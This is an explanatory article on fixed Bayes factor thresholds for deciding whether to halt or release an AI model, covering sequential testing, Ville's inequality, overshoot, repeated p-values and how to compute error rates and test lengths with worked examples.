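# Fixed Bayes factor thresholds for deciding when to halt or release an AI model: error rates under repeated testing

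## What a Bayes factor threshold is and how it can decide a release

A fixed Bayes factor threshold gives AI developers a rule for deciding whether a new model's test results are good enough to release it. The developer states two hypotheses, that the model's risk is acceptable and that it is unacceptable, and decides in advance how strong the evidence for either must be before acting. As results come in, the developer updates the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the results if the risk is unacceptable divided by their probability if it is acceptable. The developer halts the release if the Bayes factor reaches an upper threshold, releases the model if it falls to a lower one, and keeps testing while it is between the two.

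Kaur (2026) observes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that every major AI laboratory publishes safety evaluations before deploying a model, and that regulators have begun to treat these evaluations as their main empirical evidence.

### Trials, decisions and looks

The unit of testing is the trial. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines a task in its January 2026 engineering guidance as a single test with set inputs and success criteria, and a trial as one attempt at a task. A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so testers run many trials and count the outcomes. In a safety evaluation, a trial might be one request for help with a cyberattack, and the model fails if it complies.

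Whoever writes the grading criteria decides what counts as a failure, and they can get it wrong. Anthropic's model Opus 4.5 "failed" a flight-booking task by finding a loophole in the booking policy that gave the user a better result. Kaur makes the related point that a model's failure rate also depends on the prompting procedure, the scoring rule, the threat model and how testers draw their samples. Changing any of these changes the rate, even if the model stays the same. A decision based on a threshold therefore applies to the model under the conditions in which it was tested.

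"Release" means making the model available to users. "Halt" means holding it back and, in stricter versions, also stopping further development until the developer has fixed the problem. Developers have made what a Carnegie Endowment primer of September 2024 calls if-then commitments, which are promises to halt under stated conditions. However, at least one framework quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) does not specify its pass-fail criteria for red-teaming.

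Each trial takes computing time and often an expert's attention, so results come in one at a time or in batches, and it is natural to check the tally along the way. If a model fails badly in the first fifty trials, few developers will want to run the next thousand. *Bayesian inference for psychology. Part I* likens the Bayes factor to a thermometer that researchers can read at any point, and gives the case of a researcher who planned to test 40 children with severe epilepsy and found the data compelling after 20. *Efficiency in sequential testing* (Stefan, Schönbrodt and colleagues, 2022) reports that studies have consistently found that sequential designs need at least 50% fewer observations than designs with a sample size set beforehand.

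Each time the developer compares the evidence with its thresholds is called a look, and each look is another chance to act on a lucky run of results. Psychologists call repeated looking without a preset rule "optional stopping", and critics have repeatedly condemned it as a questionable research practice. A sequential test instead follows a stopping rule, which is written before the first trial and determines from the results so far whether to continue testing or stop.

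### The Bayes factor and the odds

The Bayes factor is a ratio of two probabilities of the same results:

Bayes factor = P(results | risk is unacceptable) ÷ P(results | risk is acceptable)

A value of 1 means the results were equally probable under both hypotheses. A value of 4 means the results were four times as probable if the risk is unacceptable, and a value of 1/4 means the reverse. Some authors invert the ratio, which swaps the halt and release thresholds.

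The Bayes factor is not the probability that the model is unsafe. To get that, one needs the prior odds, meaning the odds of unacceptable to acceptable risk before counting the test results. Multiplying them by the Bayes factor gives the posterior odds, the odds after counting the results:

posterior odds = prior odds × Bayes factor

*A tutorial on Bayes Factor Design Analysis using an informed prior* (Stefan, Gronau and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a Bayes factor of 6. If the two hypotheses start out equally probable, the favoured one ends at 86% and the other at 14%. A Bayes factor of 20 for "unacceptable" raises the probability that the model is unacceptable to 95% if the prior odds are 1 to 1, but only to 69% if they are 1 to 9. Two people who disagree about the prior odds can still agree on the Bayes factor, which is much of its appeal as the trigger for a public commitment.

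When each hypothesis specifies one exact failure rate, computing the Bayes factor takes only multiplication. When a hypothesis covers a range of rates, the calculation averages the probability of the results over that range, using a prior distribution to weight each rate by its plausibility.

### Where the rule comes from

The single-rate version goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who published the sequential probability ratio test in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945). After each observation, the test multiplies a running product by the ratio of the two probabilities, and it stops when the product reaches an upper or lower limit. The encyclopedia entry *Sequential Analysis* traces the theory to the testing of military equipment during the Second World War. Wald's *Sequential Method of Sampling for Deciding Between 2 Courses of Action* (1945) described the idea in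 practical terms. The user first decides what risk of each wrong choice to accept, then gathers cases until the evidence is strong enough to choose. The method was most commonly used to accept or reject a batch of manufactured articles, which is close to an AI developer's decision about whether to release a model.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys developed the Bayes factor separately from Wald's test, as a measure of evidence between scientific hypotheses. He built on his earlier work with Dorothy Wrinch and on work by J. B. S. Haldane. Later statisticians used the Bayes factor as a stopping rule in the sequential Bayes factor test, which allows each hypothesis a prior distribution over many values. Stefan and colleagues show that this test and Wald's belong to one family. If each prior puts all its weight on a single value, the Bayes factor reduces to Wald's ratio, and the tests are identical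 when they use the same thresholds.

### The running example

Suppose an acceptable model fails 5% of trials and an unacceptable one fails 10%. Assume also that the trials are independent, the failure rate stays constant, and the developer checks the results after every trial.

A failure has probability 0.10 under the "unacceptable" hypothesis and 0.05 under the "acceptable" one, so each failure multiplies the Bayes factor by 2. A pass has probability 0.90 under the first and 0.95 under the second, so each pass multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.947. The Bayes factor starts at 1, and after f failures and s passes it is 2ᶠ × 0.947ˢ. The developer halts the model if the Bayes factor reaches 20 and releases it if the Bayes factor falls to 1/20. The test ends the first time the Bayes factor reaches either threshold, which is called the crossing.

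Ten trials with failures on the fourth and the seventh go like this:

| Trial | Result | Multiply by | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | 0.947 | 0.95 |
| 2 | pass | 0.947 | 0.90 |
| 3 | pass | 0.947 | 0.85 |
| 4 | fail | 2 | 1.70 |
| 5 | pass | 0.947 | 1.61 |
| 6 | pass | 0.947 | 1.53 |
| 7 | fail | 2 | 3.05 |
| 8 | pass | 0.947 | 2.89 |
| 9 | pass | 0.947 | 2.74 |
| 10 | pass | 0.947 | 2.60 |

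The model has failed 20% of its trials, twice the unacceptable rate, but the Bayes factor is only 2.6 because ten trials is a small sample. If the model fails the next three trials, the Bayes factor reaches 20.8 on trial 13 and the developer halts. If it instead passes the next 74, the developer releases it on trial 84.

The lopsidedness comes from the rates. It takes about 13 passes to cancel one failure. The quickest possible halt takes five failures in a row, while the quickest release takes 56 straight passes. The difference is larger for rarer harms. Kaur considers rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, where a failure still doubles the Bayes factor but a pass barely lowers it, so 520 prompts without a failure reduce it only to 0.77. With those rates and a release threshold of 1/20, a developer would need nearly 6,000 trials without a failure to release the model.

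A record that includes failures can still favour the hypothesis that the model is acceptable. On Kaur's figures, with failure rates of 1% and 0.5%, a single failure in 520 prompts favours that hypothesis, because an unacceptable model would probably have failed more often. Similarly, the model in the example is released on trial 84 despite two failures.

Both rates must stay fixed once testing begins. *Sequential Anytime Valid Tests for Efficient Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) applies Wald's test to language model responses, again with two set rates. The test determines when enough sampled answers agree for the system to stop sampling and return the leading one. But the leading answer can change as samples arrive, which changes the hypotheses. According to the paper, Wald's error guarantee then no longer holds, because it assumes two hypotheses fixed in advance and a single final decision.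 A developer who redefined "acceptable" halfway through a test would lose the guarantee in much the same way.

### Why 3 and 10 are labels and not error rates

Many published designs take their thresholds from a verbal scale. Pawel and Held (2026), in *Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, name 3 and 10 as common choices, which correspond to "substantial" and "strong" evidence in Jeffreys' terms. *Precision and Decisiveness as Goals* (2026) describes a stopping rule for pass/fail data with thresholds of 3 and 1/3 and a maximum number of trials, after which testing ends with no verdict.

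The scale is in an appendix to Jeffreys' *Theory of Probability* (1948). Evidence against a hypothesis is "substantial" from a Bayes factor of about 3 (the square root of 10), "strong" from 10, "very strong" from about 32 and "decisive" from 100. Weaker evidence deserves no more than a bare mention. Jeffreys also thought odds of about 3 were hardly worth mentioning in support of a new discovery. Statlect's *Jeffreys scale* describes two later revisions. One replaced "substantial" with "moderate" because the original sounded too decisive, and the other, by Kass and Raftery, starts "strong" at 20.

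Jeffreys meant the figure to "grade the decisiveness of the evidence" and added that an error of a factor of 3 in it would seldom matter. That is reasonable for a scientist weighing a theory, but the exact number matters in a release rule. In the example, raising the threshold from 20 to 60 increases the minimum number of failures that can trigger a halt from five to six.

More importantly, the label doesn't show how often the developer would halt an acceptable model by mistake. If the developer in the example halted at 3, two failures in the first seven trials would be enough to trigger a halt, as the table shows, and an acceptable model fails at least that often 4.4% of the time. That figure covers only the first seven trials, and an acceptable model that gets through them can still be halted after a later run of failures. With other failure rates or fewer looks, the percentage would be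 different, but the evidence at the threshold would still be called "substantial".

The threshold of 20 in the example is better justified than one based on a verbal scale of evidence, because the chance of ever wrongly reaching it is at most 1/20, or 5%, however often the developer checks. *Predictive Likelihood Ratios for Language Model Watermark Detection* (2026), which tests whether a text carries a particular model's hidden statistical mark, uses the same threshold over up to 700 steps and keeps the false detection rate to at most 5%.

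### How a run of results can mislead

One of the rule's two possible errors is a false halt, which happens when an acceptable model has an unlucky run and the Bayes factor reaches 20. This happens fastest when failures cluster early, and five failures within the first 13 trials always trigger a halt. A model with a true failure rate of 5% fails that often in its first 13 trials in about one test in 3,500, and a model with a true failure rate of 10% does so in about one in 155.

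The opposite error is a false release, which happens when an unacceptable model passes often enough that the Bayes factor falls to 1/20. A model with a true failure rate of 10% passes all of its first 56 trials in about 1 in 365 tests, and the developer then releases it. An acceptable model does so in only 5.7% of tests, so most acceptable models will need a longer test.

These are only the quickest ways to reach a wrong decision. The Bayes factor can also fluctuate between the thresholds for a long time before crossing the wrong one, and the total probability of a false halt or a false release includes all of these slower paths too.

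Pawel and Held plot a simulated run in which the Bayes factor at first favours the wrong hypothesis. They generated the data under the hypothesis that an effect exists, but after about 20 observations the Bayes factor had passed 3 in favour of no effect. After about 50 observations it reversed quickly, and it soon passed 10 in favour of an effect. An experimenter who used a threshold of 3 and looked early would have stopped with the wrong answer, while one who first looked after the reversal would have reached the right one. The timing of looks is therefore as much a part of the design as the thresholds.

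A rule's operating characteristics describe how it behaves over many uses. Pawel and Held focus on four: the probability of ending at each of the two thresholds, calculated separately under each hypothesis, and the average and spread of the number of observations. In the example, the developer can use these to estimate how often it would halt an acceptable model or release an unacceptable one, how many trials it should expect to run, and how far a single test may exceed that number. The results depend on the thresholds, the two failure rates, the schedule of looks and any cap on the number of trials.

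## Why repeated looks cannot push false crossings above a fixed limit

If the model's risk is acceptable, the probability that the Bayes factor ever reaches k is at most 1/k, no matter when or how often evaluators check it. A threshold of 20 therefore limits the probability of a false halt to 5%.

### The Bayes factor as a fair bet

The French mathematician Jean Ville proved the underlying result in his 1939 thesis and thought of it in terms of gambling. *Test Martingales, Bayes Factors and p-Values* (Shafer, Shen and colleagues, 2009) describes a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets against a hypothesis at the odds the hypothesis implies. The gambler can never lose more than that dollar, and if the gambler becomes rich, the hypothesis looks doubtful.

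In the running example, the gambler bets against the hypothesis that the model is acceptable, and the Bayes factor is the gambler's money. Each failure doubles it and each pass multiplies it by 0.947. An acceptable model fails 5% of trials, so the average multiplier is:

0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 0.947 = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1

The bet is therefore fair, meaning that the expected value of the Bayes factor after the next trial equals its current value. A non-negative quantity that starts at 1 and has this property is called a test martingale.

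The two terms, 0.10 and 0.90, are the probabilities of a failure and a pass for an unacceptable model. This happens because the Bayes factor divides by the probability under "acceptable", and taking the average multiplies by that probability again. Two trials work the same way:

| Results of two trials | Probability if acceptable | Bayes factor | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| two failures | 0.0025 | 4 | 0.01 |
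| one failure, one pass | 0.0950 | 1.895 | 0.18 |
| two passes | 0.9025 | 0.898 | 0.81 |

The last column adds up to 1 because it lists the probabilities of the three outcomes for an unacceptable model. *A Good check on the Bayes factor* credits Alan Turing with the general result that the expected Bayes factor in favour of a false hypothesis is 1, regardless of sample size.

Most acceptable models end up with Bayes factors near zero, while a few with extremely bad luck have factors large enough to keep the average Bayes factor at 1. For example, an acceptable model that fails exactly 50 of its first 1,000 trials has a Bayes factor of about 1 in 18 million. As testing continues, fewer acceptable models remain near the halt threshold, so late looks add very little to the risk of a false halt.

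### Ville's inequality

Suppose the developer tests an acceptable model and freezes the Bayes factor the first time it reaches k. Until then, each trial multiplies it by 1 on average, and later trials leave it unchanged. The frozen Bayes factor therefore still has an expected value of 1 after any number of trials, n.

Now split the possible tests into those that have reached k by trial n and those that have not. In the first group, the frozen value is at least k. In the second, it is at least 0. The average over both groups is therefore at least k times the probability of being in the first group:

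1 ≥ k × P(the Bayes factor has reached k by trial n)

Dividing by k gives a probability of at most 1/k. Because n appears nowhere in the limit, the same bound holds for a hundred trials, a million trials or a test that never ends:

P(the Bayes factor ever reaches k | risk is acceptable) ≤ 1/k

This limit follows from Ville's inequality. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) illustrates it with a sequence of fair bets, in which the chance of ever doubling one's money is at most 50%. A gambler who chooses the best moment to stop still faces that limit, because the inequality already covers every moment at which the money might have doubled.

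The same reasoning covers looks at irregular intervals. A developer who checks after every 50 trials sees only some of the values that one who checks after every trial would see, so they are no more likely to see a Bayes factor of 20 or more. The limit also holds if the developer adds looks halfway through, extends the test because the results are ambiguous, or stops early because the money has run out. Statisticians call such a guarantee anytime-valid.

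Van der Pas and Grünwald (2014), in *Almost the Best of Three Worlds*, credit Edwards and colleagues (1963) with first noting that a Bayes factor test of a simple hypothesis keeps its error guarantee under any stopping rule. *A Bayes Factor Framework for Unified Parameter Estimation and Hypothesis Testing* (2024) traces the bound through Kerridge (1963), Robbins (1970) and Royall (1997). This "universal bound", as it is known in this literature, limits the probability of "misleading evidence", meaning strong evidence for the wrong hypothesis. *On the Logic (plus some history and philosophy) of Statistical Tests* (2018) quotes Royall's remark about an unscrupulous researcher who keeps collecting data to support a false hypothesis he favours: "the chances are good that he will be eternally frustrated".

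The proof requires the tested hypothesis to be simple, meaning that it gives a single set of probabilities to average over. The alternative can be more flexible, and *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) proves the martingale step for an alternative averaged over a prior. When the tested hypothesis covers many rates, the bound holds on average over the prior on those rates but can fail at particular ones, as Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald show in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors* (2020).

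The bound also depends on the assumed probabilities being right. If acceptable models failed 7% of trials, the average multiplier would be 0.07 × 2 + 0.93 × 0.947 = 1.02. The expected Bayes factor would then grow by about 2% per trial, which compounds quickly over hundreds of trials. The guarantee covers only a single test that starts at 1, so each time a developer resets the Bayes factor and tries again, there is another chance of a false crossing.

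### Repeated p-values have no such limit

The more familiar test of a hypothesis uses a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the hypothesis is true. A researcher who looks once and rejects the hypothesis when the p-value is below 0.05 will reject a true hypothesis 5% of the time. Each further look after more data gives another chance to reject it, and with a fixed cut-off, the probability of rejecting it at least once approaches 100% as the looks continue.

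Armitage, McPherson and Rowe calculated the effect in *Repeated significance tests on accumulating data* (1969). As *Sequential Analysis* reports their figures, five equally spaced looks raise the false positive rate from 5% to 14.2%. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, gives a longer table for trials that compare two treatments:

| Number of looks | Chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 when the treatments are equally good |
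|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 53% |
| no limit | 100% |

Five independent tests would give a false positive 23% of the time. The actual figure is lower because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. The false positive rate still rises with each look, and a researcher willing to keep going will eventually find a "significant" difference between identical treatments. In a survey of 40 cancer trials, Pocock found that 33 had analysed their results before the trial ended. Of the 38 that answered a question about stopping rules, 22 had none.

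Suppose a model in the running example fails 63 of 1,000 trials. An acceptable model, with a true failure rate of 5%, would fail at least that many about 4% of the time, so a one-sided test at the 5% level would reject "acceptable". But the Bayes factor is about 1/1,100, which strongly favors "acceptable", because this result is much less likely for an unacceptable model, whose true rate is 10%. As the sample grows, the p-value test rejects "acceptable" for smaller and smaller excesses over 5%, and chance keeps producing excesses of that size. A Bayes factor of 20 always requires the results to be 20 times as probable under "unacceptable" as under "acceptable", and an acceptable model becomes less likely to reach that threshold by luck as trials accumulate.

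P-value tests can keep the overall false positive rate at 5% by using a stricter cut-off at each look. Pocock's table requires a p-value below 0.0158 for five looks and below 0.0106 for ten. The researcher must set the maximum number of looks beforehand. This is practical for a clinical trial whose monitoring committee meets twice a year, but less so for an AI developer if nobody knows in advance how many batches of trials the test will need.

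Schultzberg and Frånberg (2026), in *Bayesian Inference Procedures for A/B Testing*, simulated website experiments that compare two versions of a product, with continuous checking and up to 5,000 observations per group. When the versions were equally good, a researcher who stopped at the first nominally significant result declared the new version better 30.3% of the time. Stopping when the Bayes factor passed 20 reduced this to between 1.6% and 1.9%, depending on the prior. Part of that gap arose because the Bayes factor responded to differences in either direction, but Schultzberg and Frånberg counted only false wins for the new version, which halved the Bayes factor's error rate.

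The simulation also shows that not every Bayesian method has this protection. One common rule starts from a flat prior, which treats all differences as equally plausible, and stops when the posterior probability that the new version is better exceeds 95%. Its error rate was also 30.3%, because under a flat prior it is the same rule as stopping when the p-value falls below 0.05. A release commitment that requires a "95% probability that the model is safe" could therefore have a far higher error rate under repeated looks than one that requires a Bayes factor of 20.

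This protection requires more data. When the new version was better, the Bayes factor rule needed an average of about 500 observations per group to detect the improvement, compared with 185 for the unprotected rule.

### Why the true rate is lower than 1/k

Ville's inequality sets a ceiling on the probability of misleading evidence, and most designs stay well below it. Pawel and Held examined designs with a threshold of 10, for which the ceiling is 10%, and found that the probability remained below 5% for every number of looks and every maximum sample size they tried.

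With only one look, the risk of a false halt is much further below the 5% limit. *Likelihood Based Study Designs for Time-to-Event Endpoints* (2017) gives a large-sample formula for the worst case at a single, preset sample size, Φ(−√(2 ln k)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For k = 20, this is 0.7%. Repeated looks therefore increase the risk of a false halt, and in the running example they can increase it several times over, but they can't raise it above 5%.

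For an open-ended test, the remaining gap comes from overshoot, the amount by which the Bayes factor exceeds the threshold when it crosses. The proof of Ville's inequality counts each crossing as exactly k, but the Bayes factor moves in jumps and usually lands above k. Because the average is fixed at 1, higher values at crossing mean that fewer crossings can occur.

An exact identity shows how much overshoot matters. Take any sequence of results that ends with the Bayes factor crossing 20 for the first time. By definition, its probability under "acceptable" is its probability under "unacceptable" divided by the Bayes factor. Five straight failures, for example, have a probability of 1 in 100,000 for an unacceptable model. The Bayes factor is 32, so the probability for an acceptable model is 1 in 3.2 million. Adding up all such sequences gives the total probability of a false halt:

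P(false halt) = expected value of 1/(Bayes factor at crossing), if the risk is unacceptable

Sequences that never cross the threshold contribute zero to the average. In an open-ended test with only a halt threshold, an unacceptable model is certain to cross eventually, so the false halt rate is the average of 1/(Bayes factor at crossing) over tests of unacceptable models. In *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, Fischer and Ramdas (2024) use this identity to estimate error rates by simulation. This method is efficient because simulated tests of unacceptable models tend to end quickly, while most tests of acceptable ones would never reach the halt threshold.

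In the running example, only a failure can push the Bayes factor over 20, and each failure doubles it. The Bayes factor is below 20 just before it crosses, so it is between 20 and 40 just after. For instance, after five failures and nine passes it is 19.7, and one more failure raises it to 39.3. The average of 1/(Bayes factor at crossing) is therefore between 1/40 and 1/20, so the false halt rate is between 2.5% and 5%. Averaging over the values the Bayes factor can take at crossing gives a rate of about 3.9%.

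Overshoot would disappear only if the evidence changed continuously. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) notes that Ville's inequality becomes an equality for certain continuous processes, such as those built from Brownian motion. But trials of an AI model arrive one at a time, and a rare kind of failure always causes a large jump in the evidence.

### Correcting for overshoot

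Wald knowingly ignored overshoot in his approximate thresholds. For target error rates of 5% on each side, his formulas give 19 and 1/19 instead of 20 and 1/20. Fischer and Ramdas point out that these thresholds guarantee only that the two error rates add up to no more than 10%, so one of them could exceed 5%. They call the test with 20 and 1/20 "conservative" because it keeps both rates at or below 5%.

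David Siegmund developed a more accurate approach, which he describes in *Corrected Diffusion Approximations and Their Applications*. It treats the log Bayes factor as a continuous path, which cannot overshoot the threshold, and then moves the threshold outward to allow for the average jump past it. For normally distributed measurements, the correction multiplies 1/k by roughly e^(−0.583δ), where δ is the difference between the two hypothesised means in standard deviations. With k = 20, a difference of 0.1 gives a false crossing rate of about 4.7%, and a difference of 1 gives about 2.8%. Larger differences make each observation more informative, so the jumps are larger and the simple bound is looser.

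Fischer and Ramdas instead use the overshoot to make the test faster, a method they call boosting. Suppose the Bayes factor in the example is 15. A failure would take it to 30, but 20 is enough to halt, so the extra 10 is wasted. If the method caps the value after a failure at 20, the average after the next trial becomes 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 14.2 = 14.5, which is less than the present 15. The method can then raise the value after a pass from 14.2 to 14.7, which restores the average to 15. The running value stays closer to the threshold, and the false crossing rate still cannot exceed 5%.

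In their simulations with normally distributed data, boosting reduced the average number of observations by 3.4% to 11.8%, with larger reductions when the hypotheses differed more. The gain was small for yes-or-no data sampled from a finite population, because those tests overshot only slightly. They recommend Siegmund's approximations where these are reliable, because tests that use them need even fewer observations when the data are normally distributed.

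For a public release commitment, the plain Bayes factor may still be the better choice because anyone can recompute it from the number of failures and passes. The boosted value depends on the order of the results and on the threshold chosen beforehand, and it no longer equals the Bayes factor between the two stated hypotheses. Using it saves a few percent of the trials, which seems a small benefit given that it makes the rule harder to check.

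### The same bound for releases

The proof works equally well with the hypotheses swapped. Suppose now that the model is unacceptable, and follow the inverse of the Bayes factor. Each failure halves it and each pass multiplies it by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.056. An unacceptable model fails 10% of trials, so the average multiplier is:

0.10 × 0.5 + 0.90 × 1.056 = 0.05 + 0.95 = 1

When the risk is unacceptable, the inverse of the Bayes factor is therefore a test martingale, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. It reaches 20 exactly when the Bayes factor falls to 1/20, so the false release rate is also at most 5%.

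However, the error rate for release is much closer to its limit. Only a pass can take the Bayes factor across the release threshold, and each pass lowers it by just over 5%, so it is between 0.0474 and 0.05 immediately after crossing. By the same identity with the roles reversed, an open-ended test with only a release threshold would release an unacceptable model between 4.7% and 5% of the time. For rarer harms, each pass changes the Bayes factor less, so the rate is even closer to 5%.

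Using both thresholds together slightly lowers each error rate, because a test that ends at one threshold can no longer cross the other. In the example, the false halt rate is between 2.4% and 4.8%, and the false release rate between 4.5% and 5%. The developer has a margin of safety against halting a good model but almost none against releasing a bad one, which is usually the more dangerous mistake.

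The 5% limit on false releases covers only models that the developer releases because the Bayes factor fell to 1/20. If the trial budget runs out first and the developer releases the model anyway, the limit doesn't apply.

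## How to compute the error rates and test length of a particular design

Before running the first trial, a developer can calculate how often a particular test will reach the right decision and how many trials it will need. The 1/k bound doesn't provide either figure.

A test with a maximum length can end with no decision. The chance of this is another figure to calculate, along with the chances of correct and misleading evidence and the mean and spread of the number of trials.

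### Adding up the looks

Suppose the developer in the running example checks the Bayes factor only after 100, 200 and 300 trials, and stops at 300 whatever the result. The first step is to turn the thresholds into numbers of failures. After n trials, the Bayes factor has reached 20 if the model has failed at least 0.0724n + 4.01 times, and has fallen to 1/20 if it has failed at most 0.0724n − 4.01 times.

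| Trials so far | Halt if failures are at least | Release if failures are at most |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 12 | 3 |
| 200 | 19 | 10 |
| 300 | 26 | 17 |

An unacceptable model fails 12 or more of its first 100 trials 29.7% of the time, and 3 or fewer 0.8% of the time. The other 69.5% of tests continue with between 4 and 11 failures. For each of those counts, the developer calculates the chance that the next 100 trials bring the total to 19 or more, or leave it at 10 or fewer. The tests that remain go on to the third look. Binomial probabilities are all this requires, and the results are exact:

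| After | Unacceptable model: halted | released | undecided | Acceptable model: halted | released | undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 trials | 29.7% | 0.8% | 69.5% | 0.4% | 25.8% | 73.8% |
| 200 trials | 64.5% | 1.4% | 34.1% | 0.9% | 60.7% | 38.4% |
| 300 trials | 82.7% | 1.7% | 15.6% | 1.1% | 79.1% | 19.8% |

The average test length can be calculated from the same table. For an unacceptable model, 30.5% of tests end at the first look, 35.4% at the second and 34.1% at the third, so the average is 204 trials. For an acceptable model, the average is 212. The standard deviation is about 80 trials in both cases.

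Both error rates are far below 5%, but between a sixth and a fifth of tests end undecided. A developer who wants fewer undecided tests can raise the maximum number of trials or check the results more often. The same method works for checking after every trial, but the calculation then requires a short program instead of a few binomial tables.

### Wald's approximations

Wald found formulas that need no program at all. They describe a test with two fixed failure rates, a look after every trial and no maximum length. If α is the target probability of a false halt and β that of a false release, his thresholds are:

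halt threshold A = (1 − β) ÷ α

release threshold B = β ÷ (1 − α)

Stefan and colleagues give the example of α = 5% and β = 10%, which leads to thresholds of 18 and 0.105. The formulas also work in reverse, which is more useful when the thresholds are already fixed:

α ≈ (1 − B) ÷ (A − B)

β ≈ B(A − 1) ÷ (A − B)

With thresholds of 20 and 1/20, both come to 0.95/19.95, or about 4.8%.

For the length of the test, it helps to take logarithms, because the log Bayes factor adds up from trial to trial. A failure adds 0.693 and a pass subtracts 0.054. An unacceptable model fails 10% of trials, so its log Bayes factor rises by an average of 0.0207 per trial. The halt threshold is at +3.00 on this scale and the release threshold at −3.00. Since 95.2% of tests end at the first and 4.8% at the second, the average final value is 2.71. Dividing the average distance by the average step gives the average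 number of trials:

2.71 ÷ 0.0207 ≈ 131 trials for an unacceptable model

2.71 ÷ 0.0167 ≈ 162 trials for an acceptable model

The acceptable model takes longer because its log Bayes factor drifts more slowly, by 0.0167 per trial in the downward direction.

These approximations ignore overshoot. Allowing for it raises the averages to about 143 and 167 trials. The false halt rate becomes just under 4% and the false release rate about 4.7%. Stefan and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated comparisons of two group means with thresholds of 18 and 0.105. The false positive rate was 3.9% instead of 5%. The false negative rate was 9.0% when the alternative hypothesis specified a small difference between the groups and 5.2% when it specified a large one.

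A test with a fixed number of trials needs about 300 for similar error rates. It would halt the model at 22 or more failures, with a 4.9% chance of a false halt and a 4.6% chance of a false release. The sequential test therefore saves roughly half the trials on average. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no other test with error rates as low needs fewer trials on average under either hypothesis, so a developer who wants a much shorter test has to accept more errors or compare failure rates that are further apart.

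Test length varies widely around the average. In the running example, the standard deviation is roughly 100 trials, and about one test in ten is still undecided after 300, when the fixed-size test would have finished. Tests take longest for models whose failure rate lies between the two rates. At a failure rate of about 7.2%, the effects of failures and passes on the log Bayes factor cancel on average, and Wald's approximation gives an average length of 240 trials.

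### Rarer failures need longer tests

The length of the test grows in proportion as the harm becomes rarer. Kaur gives a formula for the shortest possible release, in which the model never fails. If p is the unacceptable rate, r is the acceptable rate divided by the unacceptable one, and the release threshold is τ, the number of trials is approximately:

n ≈ ln(1/τ) ÷ [p(1 − r)]

For a threshold of 1/20 and an acceptable rate half the unacceptable one, this is about 6/p. Wald's approximation gives the averages, again with thresholds of 20 and 1/20:

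| Rates compared | Shortest possible release | Average if unacceptable | Average if acceptable | Fixed-size test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 56 | 131 | 162 | 300 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 595 | 1,390 | 1,750 | 3,200 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 5,987 | 14,000 | 17,700 | 32,000 |

An acceptable model usually needs about three times as many tests as the shortest possible release, because it will probably fail a few of them. A plan that allows only enough tests for a run without failures would be too short for most acceptable models.

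Calculating a test's length also requires stronger assumptions than the error guarantee does. *agent-risk* (2026) describes a two-threshold test for certifying changes to AI agents. Its limit on the chance of wrongly certifying a harmful agent requires only that every episode has at least a stated probability of harm, given the earlier episodes. Its figures for the chance of certifying a good agent and for the average number of episodes require independent episodes with a constant rate of harm. If those assumptions fail, the test could still protect against a false release, but the developer could be badly wrong about how many episodes it will need.

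### Simulating the test

Wald's formulas don't account for a maximum test length, irregularly timed looks at the data, or a hypothesis that covers a range of failure rates. Simulation can handle all three. The developer picks a true failure rate, simulates thousands of tests at that rate, applies the stopping rule to each, and counts how many end in a halt, a release or no decision. Psychologists call this method Bayes factor design analysis, after the 2018 paper of that title, which proposed it because almost nobody had written about planning experiments around Bayes factors.

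In *Sequential hypothesis testing with Bayes factors* (2017), Schönbrodt, Wagenmakers and colleagues used simulations to compare sequential Bayes factor tests of the difference between two groups with the best conventional tests that use a fixed sample size. The sequential tests typically needed samples 50% to 70% smaller, with the same or a lower rate of wrong conclusions.

The Japanese internet company Rakuten published a simplified version of that study, *Bayes Factor Experiment with Optional Stopping*, with its open-source testing software. It simulates 5,000 experiments at each threshold, with a first look after 20 observations and a maximum of 1,000. The medium effect in the table is half a standard deviation.

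| Threshold | False positives when there is no effect | Average observations | Medium effects missed | Average observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6.4% | 24 | 14.5% | 26 |
| 5 | 5.4% | 49 | 1.7% | 33 |
| 7 | 4.4% | 100 | 0.02% | 37 |
| 10 | 3.8% | 205 | 0% | 39 |

At a threshold of 3, the false positive rate is 6.4%, well below the 33% that the 1/k bound allows. This is partly because the first look comes late, which prevents stopping on chance results in the first few observations. Raising the threshold to 10 lowers the rate only to 3.8% and makes experiments with no effect more than eight times as long. The miss rate falls much more, from 14.5% to zero in 5,000 runs. A developer who knew only the bound would have expected the higher threshold mainly to reduce false positives.

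The last column also shows that, at high thresholds, experiments with a real effect finish much sooner than those without one. Evidence for no effect builds up slowly because the hypothesis of an effect in these simulations covers a wide range of sizes, including some close to zero. Stefan and colleagues mention this as one reason to choose unequal thresholds.

Simulated error rates are subject to random error. With 10,000 simulated tests, an estimate of 5% is accurate to within about 0.4 percentage points, and halving that margin takes four times as many tests. Searching for good thresholds can also be slow. Stefan and colleagues cut the computing time from several hours to a few seconds by generating the sequences of evidence once, then stopping the same sequences at each pair of thresholds they wanted to try.

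### Calculating without simulation

Pawel and Held avoid simulation by using the z-value, which is the difference between an estimate and the value under the tested hypothesis, measured in standard errors. For many kinds of Bayes factor, a threshold at a given look corresponds to a particular z-value. When both hypotheses specify a single value, separated by a distance d, and the standard error at that look is s, the Bayes factor in favour of the second hypothesis reaches k when:

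z = d/(2s) + (s/d) × ln k

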